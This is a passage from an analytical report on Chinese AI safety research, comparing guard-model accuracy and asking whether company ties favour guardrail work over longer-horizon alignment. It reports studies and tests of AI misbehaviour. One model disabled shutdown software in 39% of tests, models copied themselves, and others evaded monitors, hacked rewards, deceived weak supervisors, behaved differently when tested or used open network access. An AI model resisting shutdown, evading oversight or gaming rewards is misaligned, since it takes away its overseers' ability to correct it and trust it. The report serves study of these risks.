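Precision is the share of blocked prompts that really are harmful. Here it is 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard model catches, which is 90%. The F1 score combines the two:

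F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is about 46%. The table compares two ways to improve the guard model, again with hypothetical numbers.

| | Original guard model | Recall raised to 95% | False alarms cut to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 9,000 | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts wrongly blocked | 19,800 | 19,800 | 9,900 |
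| Precision | 31% | 32% | 48% |
| F1 | 46% | 48% | 62% |

Cutting the false alarm rate by one percentage point lets 9,900 more harmless prompts through each day. If employees spent one minute checking each blocked prompt, the daily work would fall from 480 hours to 315. Raising recall by five points stops only 500 more harmful prompts and hardly changes F1, but those 500 could matter far more if some involve a biological weapon. F1 counts every missed prompt equally, so a company that tries only to raise F1 could neglect the rare mistakes with the worst consequences.

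A second check, as PGuard's developers propose, can reduce the number of harmless prompts blocked. Suppose a slower guard model reviews the 28,800 blocked prompts, keeps 95% of the harmful ones blocked and releases 90% of the harmless ones. The system then blocks 8,550 harmful prompts and 1,980 harmless ones, and precision rises to 81%. The slower model handles less than 3% of the traffic, so it adds only a modest amount of computation. The gain would be smaller if both models tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they were trained on similar data.

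F1 also depends heavily on the share of harmful prompts in the test. The original guard model in the table would score an F1 of about 94% on a test with 57% harmful prompts, even with the same recall and false-alarm rate. A company can therefore use published F1 scores to rank guard models on the same test, but not to estimate how many of its customers a filter will wrongly block.

### Scores from Alibaba and from outsiders

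Alibaba reported that the largest version of Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 of 90.0 over seven English tests of harmful prompts, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best rival in that comparison. But for each test, the developers used whichever of strict or loose mode scored higher. Averaging the same reported scores for one mode at a time gives about 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both slightly below PolyGuard.

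The two modes are useful because the line between safe and unsafe differs from test to test. On one test, Qwen3Guard scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode, while on another it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. A company that knows its own rules can choose the mode that fits them. But it can't switch modes to match each customer's unstated idea of harm, so most services should expect a score below the combined average.

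A more recent test comes from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, both in Saudi Arabia. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts in English and Chinese. Four reasoning models replied to the prompts, including two whose usual refusals had been suppressed. The guard models judged the prompts, the reasoning and the final answers. The table shows selected F1 scores.

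| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 | 88.2% | 76.6% | 81.7% |
| PolyGuard | 8 | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |

Alibaba's models were still competitive in August 2026. PolyGuard was best at judging prompts, while the larger YuFeng-XGuard led on reasoning and final answers. The smaller version almost matched the larger one on prompts, so a company that only checks what users type could save a lot of computing power by using it. The smaller version was much weaker on reasoning, which is longer and can mix safe and unsafe passages.

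YuFeng-XGuard may have had an advantage. The harmful prompts came from S-Eval, a data set that had also supplied the model's risk categories and much of its training data. The correct labels were mostly decided by a majority vote of three language models, including one from Alibaba's Qwen series. Humans reviewed a label only when none of the models in the majority could quote a passage to support it. A high score therefore partly measures agreement with other language models.

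Wu and colleagues also asked each guard model to quote the words that justified its decision. YuFeng-XGuard did best, but its quotations overlapped with the reference quotations by only 12% to 15%. A guard model can give the right label and still quote a different passage, so the low overlap doesn't mean its decisions were random. But a moderator can't rely on its explanation to identify the actual problem.

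PGuard's developers report an average F1 of 0.836 on text prompts, a little below Qwen3Guard. On prompts with images, it reached 0.741, compared with 0.474 for Llama Guard 4. These are the company's own results on other tests, so they do not show where PGuard would rank in the Saudi comparison. Some companies might still accept slightly lower accuracy because PGuard adds so little delay.

### Models that conceal their aims

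People already try to get criminal advice from chatbots, and guard models and safety training deal with this problem. Better protection against disguised requests will still be useful when models become more capable and their advice more dangerous. Companies could also use fast monitors to watch AI agents on long tasks, where no person could read every step.

A model that hides its aims poses a different problem because its output may look harmless. For example, an AI system reviewing a company's software could deliberately omit a security flaw that it could use later, and its report would contain no banned content. To catch the omission, a guard model would have to find the flaw itself, and one with 8 billion parameters will often be worse at this than the system it supervises. Neither Qwen3Guard's nine risk categories nor YuFeng-XGuard's 28 include deception by the model. A company could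 add such a category to YuFeng-XGuard with a written instruction, but the guard model would still be checking only the text.

Reading the model's reasoning provides more information, but not enough to rule out concealment. In the example that Wu and colleagues give, the model describes ways to get a banned item past airport security in its reasoning and then refuses to help. The unsafe content is visible in that case, but a deceptive model might write innocent reasoning for a harmful decision. Jackson cites some evidence that written reasoning can be incomplete, from Anthropic research in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning usually left out what had influenced its answers.

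After safety training, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests could get the same StrongREJECT score as one that refuses only when it expects a test. To tell them apart, researchers would need to change whether the model believes it is being watched and see whether its behaviour changes. STAIR has a further weakness because the model rates the safety of its own answers. This saves money on human reviewers and seems to work for current models, but a deceptive model could rate its unsafe answers as safe.

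PGuard's method is the most promising for longer-horizon alignment, since internal states might contain signs of deception that the text does not. However, its developers labelled segments of text by risk category, so it is trained to detect harmful content rather than deception. Researchers could reuse the design with a model they had trained to hide a goal, and check whether its internal states reveal the goal. The hard part would be showing that a detector trained on this artificial case also works on a model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

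## Longer-horizon research by groups with company ties

Some university groups with company ties study models that conceal their aims, along with other problems that a product filter cannot solve. Their papers are the best evidence against the claim that company ties displace longer-horizon alignment research. The strength of this evidence depends on when the work began, who paid for it and whether it needed anything only a company could supply.

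### Strong models and weak supervisors

Much research on overseeing very capable systems uses weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weak model (the teacher). OpenAI researchers introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could have done with a perfect teacher.

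*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) explains the usual measure, called the performance gap recovered:

Gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (perfectly taught copy's score − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 72% and a perfectly taught copy of the student 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 missing points, or 60%. When OpenAI used a model at the level of GPT-2 to teach GPT-4, the student did better than its teacher. This result is encouraging, but an average score doesn't show where the student's remaining mistakes are.

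*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examines those mistakes. Five of the eight authors, including the first author and the corresponding author, work at Renmin University of China in Beijing. The other three work on WeChat at Tencent. The researchers acknowledge funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the Beijing Nova Program, but none from Tencent.

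The researchers tested whether a student model with two conflicting goals would fail mainly on questions its teacher model could not check. The main goal was to be harmless. Each question offered two answers to a prompt, and the model had to choose the less harmful one. The teacher learned from 4,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled 4,000 more for the student. The test used another 4,000.

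The researchers added the second goal in two ways. In one version, training rewarded the student for a harmful choice whenever it already favored that choice. In the other, the student also learned from 4,000 examples of helpful answers. Helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness, for instance when somebody asks for dangerous advice.

With the second goal, the student got some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The researchers counted how many of these were questions that the strong model, but not the weak one, answered correctly with at least 75% confidence after training on correct answers.

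Deception score = new mistakes on questions that only the strong model knew / all new mistakes

If the second goal caused 200 new mistakes and 100 of them were on such questions, the score would be 0.5. In the first experiments the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest version of GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap in ability between teacher and student widened. The pattern also appeared when the student was given only the teacher's choices without its confidence, and in extra tests with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters.

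It is less clear that the student was deceiving anyone. A stronger student can answer more questions that its teacher can't, so more of its mistakes would fall on those questions by chance. Yang and colleagues checked this for one teacher and found that the score grew faster than the share of such questions. But the teacher's labels are also least reliable on these questions. The student may have learned them badly, in which case a small push from the second goal could change its choice.

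The researchers then trained the student only on labels that were both correct and confident, and the score did not fall. Bad labels therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although this filtering also left the student with no training on the questions its teacher found hard. A human supervisor in the teacher's position would miss these mistakes whatever their cause. Adding a medium-sized model, which learned from the weak model and then taught the strong one, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

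The study has no obvious use in WeChat, so it is a clear counterexample to the idea that companies join academic safety work only to get filters. But shared authorship is a weak tie to a company, and the paper can't show what happens to a group that depends on Tencent's funding.

### Why safety training wears off

Weak-to-strong training is useful only if the student keeps what it has learned. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models tend to slip back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. All ten authors list Peking University as their only affiliation, including the last author, Yang Yaodong, who is chief scientist of the robotics company PsiBot. The paper won a best-paper award at the ACL conference in July 2025, which is probably the ACL prize that PsiBot claims in its publicity.

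The argument relies on a link between prediction and compression. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program can use those probabilities to store text in less space. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs, so training a model to predict is equivalent to training it to compress.

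A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. It saves the most space by fitting the largest body of text, which is the pretraining data. Developers then align the model with a much smaller set of examples. Ji and colleagues worked out what should happen if someone later trains the model on a little new data:

Speed at which the fit to alignment data worsens ≈ k × speed at which the fit to pretraining data worsens

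Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, the model should lose its safety training roughly 1,000 times as fast as it loses what it learned in pretraining. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the softer spring further.

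The experiments matter more than the formula because of two assumptions in the proof. The first is that the data follow a particular statistical pattern, which the researchers name as the proof's main weakness. The second is that the model learned from all the data together. Developers actually train in stages, and the most recent stage may have more influence than its size suggests.

The first experiment tested whether moving a model back towards its original state is easier than moving it forward. The researchers trained Llama models on a set of examples and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained an earlier copy on answers from a later one, and a later copy on answers from an earlier one. Going backwards produced a lower training loss, meaning a closer fit, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three data sets. The difference varied widely. For one model,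 the loss was 0.159 going backwards and 0.202 going forwards on general instructions, but 0.1719 and 0.1721 on questions about truthfulness. The earlier copies' answers might have been easier to predict for some other reason.

The second experiment is closer to what an attacker would do. The researchers trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training were safest at first but deteriorated fastest after a few unsafe examples. The decline then slowed, as the theory predicts for a model already close to its pretrained state. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

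The effect increased with model size across Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, that were pretrained on more data. If the trend continues, the safety training of a model like GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, could be especially easy to undo once its weights are public. That is a large extrapolation, though, because the largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters.

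The paper counts as longer-horizon alignment under the rule set out earlier, but it first appeared in June 2024, three months before PsiBot was founded. That limits its value as evidence about company ties, because the company could not have discouraged the group from starting it.

### Deception, oversight and reward hacking

*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, from Yang Yaodong's group, is better evidence. Yang wrote it with researchers including Guo Yike, the provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Concordia AI summarises it in *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). It came out in about May 2025, some three months after the robotics paper Yang published through PsiBot's joint laboratory. The model checks its reasoning for signs of deception as it works through a problem, and the training rewards it according to that check. On a new benchmark covering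 five kinds of deception, including flattery and hiding abilities, the method reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8%.

Like STAIR, the method relies on the model's judgement of itself. The date matters more than the result for the question of company ties, because it shows that a professor with a senior role at a robotics company was still publishing on deceptive alignment.

Companies have also worked on oversight themselves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a paper from Alibaba's Damo Academy, *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In the paper's method, two strong models argue about a question, and a weak model uses their arguments to become a better supervisor. The method was especially useful when a group of small models acted as supervisors. The summary names no university, so Alibaba seems to have chosen this subject without an academic partner.

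The same newsletter covers a paper on recursive self-critiquing by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Suppose a model writes a proof that is too long for a person to check. A second model criticises the proof, a third criticises that criticism, and the person judges only the last and shortest step. In the experiments, people often judged a criticism of a criticism more easily and accurately than the original answer. Current models were poor at criticising their own work in this way, so the method still depends on people.

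Company researchers also work on interpretability. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists *Safe-SAIL* (September 2025), by researchers from Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. *Safe-SAIL* uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal states into many separate features, to look for features connected with safety. A company could use these features to build a better filter, and an alignment researcher could use them to look for hidden goals. Another paper in the list, by researchers from Tsinghua, the model developer 01.AI and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, is closer to guardrail research because it tests the safety of AI search agents.

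Of the longer-horizon problems, companies have the clearest reason to study reward hacking, which Zhipu tried to prevent when it trained GLM-5.3. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that reward hacking inevitably results from training a model hard towards an imperfect goal, and is not a bug that developers can patch. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek has worked on reducing reward hacking in agents. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-authored by the company's founder, that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy".

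Companies therefore tend to join longer-horizon alignment research that could be useful to their business. Reward hacking affects products now, and cheaper ways to check answers would save money for any company that pays people to rate them. Tencent's study of weak supervisors and Alibaba's work on debate have a less direct commercial use, but both companies train large models and may expect to need such methods within a few years.

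### Tests with no declared company partner

If company ties were crowding out longer-horizon research, groups without those ties should be doing noticeably different work. One possible example is a Shanghai safety laboratory with links to Fudan University. Thorbecke (2026) reports in her newspaper column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that the laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of a loss of human control were already present and measurable. The column gives no scores and does not name the laboratory, so it is unclear whether any company is a member.

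Fudan researchers had worked on similar questions before. In a study covered by BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they gave two public models, from Meta and Alibaba, the software tools to act on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model made a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The models were following instructions, so the result is evidence of ability, not motive. In a 2025 preprint, Fudan researchers studied behaviour that nobody had requested and found that models sometimes acted more safely when they recognised a test. More capable models did so more often.

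The other natural comparison is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Superalignment, whose public profile names no company. The laboratory aims to combine outside supervision of a model with changes to its internal workings, and its staff include computer scientists, psychologists and brain scientists. In May 2025 it and other institutions published a paper on moving from weak-to-strong alignment to "human-AI co-alignment". It also plans demonstrations on frontier models, for which it would need open weights or a developer's help.

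Both laboratories have published only on subjects that the tied groups also study. The Beijing laboratory's interest in weak-to-strong alignment overlaps with the study by Renmin and Tencent, and Fudan's interest in models that behave differently when tested overlaps with Yang Yaodong's work on deception.

The most detailed recent study also lists no company. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict dangerous behaviour before it happens. The authors work at Tsinghua, the state-backed Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the University of Cambridge. They score a model on three factors and multiply the results:

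Loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × capability to cause harm × ability to evade monitoring

The overall score is the product of the three factor scores, so a model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for ability to evade monitoring gets 0.2. A highly capable model with no misaligned motive scores zero. The researchers used 29 tasks to measure 13 narrower traits within these factors, such as self-preservation, skill at cyberattacks and sabotage.

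They then ran 13 models from eight developers through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, failed to notice. The overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, so it explained about 71% of the variation between them. For individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, and the score explained only about a third of the variation. The score is therefore much better at ranking models than at predicting what a model will do in a given situation.

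Risk depended on more than capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor. Qwen models had stronger misaligned motives when they reasoned before answering. The researchers lowered failure rates by tailoring training or monitoring to a model's particular weaknesses.

The prediction is less impressive than the correlation suggests. Each scenario combined traits that the researchers had already measured, and evading a monitor was part of both the score and the definition of failure. They also designed each scenario around a particular motive, so the failure rates don't show how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. A stronger test would use scenarios from another team.

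The paper's list of affiliations omits some company connections. Dong Yinpeng, the corresponding author, and Zhang Yichi, a co-first author, worked with RealAI and Alibaba on safety training in 2025. Another author, Li Xiaojian of Tsinghua, is probably the doctoral candidate who founded the company Fangcun Leap. Dong and Zhang moved from safety training to loss of control, which is the opposite of what we would expect if company ties crowded out longer-horizon research. However, they may have published the later work without company partners because no company was interested.

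Li's company appears to be doing similar research. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations that Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran on a DeepSeek model. When the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the model was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

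If Fangcun AI is Li's firm, these tests are an example of a company tie encouraging longer-horizon work, although the firm, like other safety companies, would have an interest in alarming results. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the findings. Model developers sometimes pay for such tests themselves. Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek hired an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

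### What company partners added

The table shows which models the main studies used. None of these studies needed a company's private model.

| Study | Company authors | Models | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Three from Tencent | GPT-2, OPT, Mistral, Llama | Public weights |
| Ji and colleagues | None | Llama, Gemma, Qwen, TinyLlama | Public weights |
| Fudan self-replication study | None named | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | Public weights |
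| Huang and colleagues | None listed | 13 models from eight developers | Open and closed models |
| Fangcun AI's tests | The testers may be a company | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Public API |

Companies still made the research possible by training and releasing most of the models. But anyone could download those models or pay to use them, so a university didn't need an agreement with a company, a shared laboratory or a professor with a company post. The Fudan researchers used ordinary graphics chips. Fangcun AI said DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing power or private access. Tencent's staff may have contributed ideas and labour to the study of weak supervisors, but a university group could have run most of the study's experiments alone.

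A company partner would contribute more to the next round of research. Ji and colleagues could test the effect of pretraining data only because TinyLlama's developers had released versions from several points in its training. A group repeating the test on a model 100 times larger would need similar versions from a commercial developer, or enough computing power to train such a model itself. The researchers say cost kept them from following the effect through all of training.

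Developers also see behaviour during training that outsiders cannot. According to Colville, technical papers from Chinese companies describe agents that used network access left open in their test environments and in some cases crashed internal systems. A university can simulate such an incident, but it can't find out how often real ones happen or which kind of training makes them more likely.

Chinese companies may not have many serious incidents to share yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they face the risks American companies describe. Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals* found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models showed behaviour such as deception or self-copying, mostly in controlled experiments. It found no evidence that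 any of the agents had escaped to the wider internet on their own. However, companies don't have to disclose such incidents, so a researcher inside a joint laboratory might know of cases Reuters could not find.

That access would help alignment research only if the company let the researchers publish. None of the studies above relied on a company's private training records, so they do not show whether a company would allow publication of work that did. They do show that researchers with company ties can study deception and loss of control when public models are enough. A group that needed internal records to study why an agent misbehaved would depend much more on its partner, and the partner would have more reason to object to the results.

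## What counts of papers and co-authors show

A handful of papers is too small a sample to show how often researchers with company ties do longer-horizon work. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety that gives a rough idea of the whole field.

### How Concordia sorts papers

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia included only papers and preprints that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and were about large models or AI models for scientific research. It acknowledged that this left out many safety papers about smaller models. It also excluded some security topics, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, but kept attacks that change a model's behaviour and the misuse of models for hacking or weapons.

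The database then divides papers by research direction, but these directions do not match the distinction between guardrails and longer-horizon alignment, as the table shows. The table's last column is a judgement based on the examples.

| Concordia's direction | Examples | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making a model forget harmful knowledge; using weaker models to correct stronger ones | Either |
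| Robustness | Images that fool chatbots; hidden triggers in shopping agents | Mostly guardrails |
| Systemic safety | Watermarks; deepfake detection; misuse of AI in chemistry | Guardrails or evaluation |
| Monitoring: evaluations | Tests for help with cyberattacks; tests for power-seeking | Evaluation |
| Monitoring: interpretability | Reading a model's beliefs from its internal states | Mostly longer-horizon alignment |
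| Monitoring: other | Trojans; whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | Either |

Alignment was the largest research direction in 2024, while few papers tried to explain the inner workings of frontier models. The "alignment" category includes both better ways to make chatbots refuse requests and research on supervising models more capable than people, so its share could grow without any increase in longer-term research.

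Evaluations are just as mixed in what they test. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said in its review of 2024 that the database held more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations. One benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for Chinese values such as harmony, while one from Tianjin University tests for self-awareness and power-seeking.

Titles are also an unreliable way to tell longer-horizon research from work on guardrails. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), one of the Chinese papers discussed in *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, shows how altered inputs can make robot-control models fail, though its title sounds like longer-horizon research. The same group published a defence six months later. Both papers are closer to guardrail work because they concern attacks on current systems.

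### More papers and more groups

Concordia's 2024 report counted an average of six papers a month over seven months, then nearly 15 a month over the next six. The number reached about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

The last two figures are for single months, and conference deadlines can bunch papers together. Even without deadlines, chance would typically move a monthly count of this size by six to eight papers. The rise of 21 papers is therefore probably real, but the growth rate of 58% is uncertain. The podcast gives a figure of 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, which suggests that April was not an unusual month.

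Concordia AI's 2026 report, released on 14 July with an interactive website, covers July 2025 to June 2026 and identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The 2024 edition identified 11, also mostly at universities, but the two totals may not be comparable.

In 2024 a group qualified as a key group if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on three or more papers in the database. Because this threshold is fixed, the number of key groups rises as existing groups publish more, even if nobody new enters the field.

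Concordia also set a much higher threshold for its list in May 2024 than in October 2023, so the list shrank from 13 groups to 11 even though monthly output had more than doubled. EconoTimes does not explain how groups or papers qualified in 2026, so the increase from 11 groups to 28 is weak evidence of how fast the field grew.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, is a large presence in the field. It co-authored about one in ten papers, or roughly six a month at the April rate. Its papers may also have university or company authors, so subtracting its share from the total is not a reliable way to measure work by universities and companies.

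A university group can still have ties to companies. In 2024, for example, Concordia merged two Tsinghua groups into one entry because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both. Huang had founded the counselling company Lingxin more than two years earlier. The count of 20 university groups out of 28 therefore shows where researchers work but doesn't measure how many groups have company ties.

### Topics of papers with company authors

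To test whether company ties favour work on guardrails, a researcher needs data that links each paper's topic to its authors' company ties. The 2024 report describes topics and institutions separately. EconoTimes lists the 2026 groups by institution but does not break down papers by topic.

The notable papers in the 2024 report give a rough idea. At least seven involved a company:

- ByteDance's Responsible AI team wrote two papers on making models forget information and one on watermarking text.
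- Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's research arm in the region, worked on written safety guidelines for models and on the misuse of AI in science.
- RealAI and a Tsinghua group tested whether altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.
- WeChat's AI researchers and Peking University planted hidden triggers in AI agents.

None of the seven papers with company co-authors was mainly about deception by models or supervising systems more capable than people. The papers without company co-authors included Yang Yaodong's work on weak-to-strong correction and Tianjin's tests for power-seeking. This fits the claim that companies prefer research they can use in current products.

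But the report's editors chose these papers as examples rather than as a representative sample, and the selection stops in May 2024. Tencent's later study of weak supervisors and Alibaba's later work on debate do not fit the pattern. Several university papers, including Fudan's on watermarking and forgetting, covered the same subjects as ByteDance's.

Evidence from the United States would apply only partly to China. A US study of company influence could compare company laboratories with independent nonprofits. In China, universities do most of the work that such nonprofits do in the US, so the useful comparison is between professors with and without company ties. A finding that an American company's staff prefer product safety would not show how company money affects a professor who keeps a university job.

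The safety of finished models provides a different kind of evidence. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its risk monitoring platform that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Developers may have put more work into preventing misuse, or they may have worked equally hard on both and found misuse easier to prevent. The platform also covers American models, so its results provide little evidence about Chinese universities.

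### How a 20-point gap could arise without company influence

Suppose someone built the combined table and found that groups with company ties devoted 70% of their safety papers to guardrails, compared with 50% for groups without ties. The difference of 20 percentage points would not by itself show that companies had moved research towards guardrails.

The whole gap could instead come from the researchers' original fields. Computer security researchers already study attacks and defences, so suppose that 80% of their safety papers are about guardrails, with or without a company partner. Suppose the figure is 40% for researchers from machine learning theory, again with or without a partner. Companies mostly choose partners from computer security.

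| | Groups with company ties | Groups without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by security researchers | 75 | 25 |
| Guardrail papers among them (80%) | 60 | 20 |
| Papers by theory researchers | 25 | 75 |
| Guardrail papers among them (40%) | 10 | 30 |
| All guardrail papers, out of 100 | 70 | 50 |

In this example the company tie changes nobody's research. The gap would vanish if the researcher compared only groups in the same field, such as security or theory. The comparison has to use each group's field before the tie. Otherwise a theorist who moved into security because of a company tie would count as a security researcher, and the comparison would hide the company's influence.

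The before-and-after comparison described earlier could distinguish the two explanations. If companies had merely selected these groups, the figure would also have been 70% in the groups' earlier papers.

Differences in starting field can also hide a real effect. If companies chose mostly theorists and raised their figure from 40% to 50%, the groups with company ties could look the same as a mix of theorists and security researchers without them.

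Concordia's database starts too late to include papers from before many of these ties began. Its 2024 edition starts in April 2023, after the founding of RealAI, Zhipu and Lingxin. ByteDance's laboratory with Tsinghua AIR and Yang's post at PsiBot both date from autumn 2024, so the database could provide only about a year and a half of earlier papers for comparison.

The small number of papers is another difficulty. If a group publishes three safety papers a year, changing the subject of one would move its guardrail share by 33 percentage points. Pooling groups helps, but it takes many papers. If tied and untied groups both devoted 60% of their work to guardrails, samples of 30 papers from each would still differ by at least 20 points by chance about one time in seven. With 100 papers in each sample, that would happen about one time in 200. The odds of a misleading result are higher in practice,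 because papers from the same group tend to resemble each other.

### Work that the database misses

The frontier rule probably removes more guardrail work than longer-horizon work, because many product filters are small models. If a group with a company partner writes 10 longer-horizon papers and 20 guardrail papers, guardrails make up 67% of its output. If 12 of those guardrail papers are about small models, a database that leaves them out would hold eight guardrail papers out of 18, or 44%, and make the group look more interested in longer-horizon research than it is.

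The same rule can give a misleading picture of a researcher's career. It would leave out the early work of Zhu Jun's group on image classifiers but keep his later work on language models, so he could seem to have taken up AI safety only after he founded a company.

Companies may also keep their safety work private. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021. It found published, model-specific safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and nine of those had results by launch. The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* adds that the companies could have run tests without publishing them.

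These figures cover model releases rather than research papers, and they include years when fewer developers anywhere published such tests. They still suggest that published work may be a poor guide to what a company does internally, including any tests a professor helps it run.

A company's name on a paper can overstate its ties to a university group, because it may reflect only an internship. But a professor who owns shares in a start-up may list only the university as an affiliation.

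If such errors are random, they make any real difference look smaller. Suppose the true guardrail shares are 70% for tied papers and 50% for untied ones, but a quarter of the papers counted in each category belong in the other. The measured shares would be 65% and 55%, so the gap would look half its true size. A count based only on affiliations could therefore find little difference even if company ties had a large effect.

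Concordia identifies key groups using only a paper's last few authors, while interns and junior company staff are usually listed earlier. A group can therefore qualify as a university group even if company employees did much of the work on its papers. Location can also mislead, since researchers in the United States wrote the relevant safety papers from ByteDance Research, a unit of ByteDance.

A better data set is feasible. The Effective Altruism Forum post *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* describes using Anthropic's model Claude to condense the field's papers into a searchable database. A similar project could record every affiliation on each Chinese paper, the funding it acknowledges and the main comparison in its experiments. People would need to check a sample by hand, especially papers that test both a guardrail and a more general theory. They would also have to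 search company records for shareholdings and dual posts, because a model can't extract information that a paper omits.

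## Rules, money and customers as rival explanations

All research groups face government rules, scarce funding and paying customers, which could push them to build guardrails whether or not they have a company partner. Even a complete record of papers and company ties would leave out these pressures. If they explain most of the pattern, groups that cut their company ties would go on building much the same guardrails.

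### What a filing requires

Before a company in China offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, it must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to ChinaTalk, the company has to write a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages on its training data and security measures, and list at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 risk categories, such as political sensitivity, violence and discrimination. It must also test the model on sensitive questions (20,000 to 70,000, according to the Wall Street Journal) to show that the model refuses the ones it should and still answers ordinary ones.

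A keyword filter can't distinguish a history student's question from a forbidden one that uses the same words. To pass the question test, a company needs refusal training or a guard model with few false alarms, and university groups know how to build both. None of these steps checks whether a model would deceive its operators or resist a shutdown. The regulator rarely emphasises misalignment or the risk that models will help people make biological and chemical weapons, and ChinaTalk found little official response when leading Chinese companies did badly on tests of such risks.

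Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, recalls in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. Filing has since become quicker and more like registration, but companies still spend many staff hours on it, the overwhelming majority of them on political and social content.

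The same requirements apply to a student start-up and to Alibaba, which has 67 of the more than 6,000 filings. Huawei has ten and DeepSeek three. The rule therefore affects companies whether or not they have university partners. But university researchers don't have to file anything to publish a paper, so the rule affects them mainly when a company needs a filter or a state body funds one.

Rules and company ties can together shape a university group's research. Huawei and Zhejiang University, for example, trained DeepSeek-R1-Safe to refuse politically sensitive requests. Huawei wanted those refusals because of official content standards, and the university's researchers worked on them because of the partnership. In such cases, ending the tie could change a group's research even though the demand began with the regulator.

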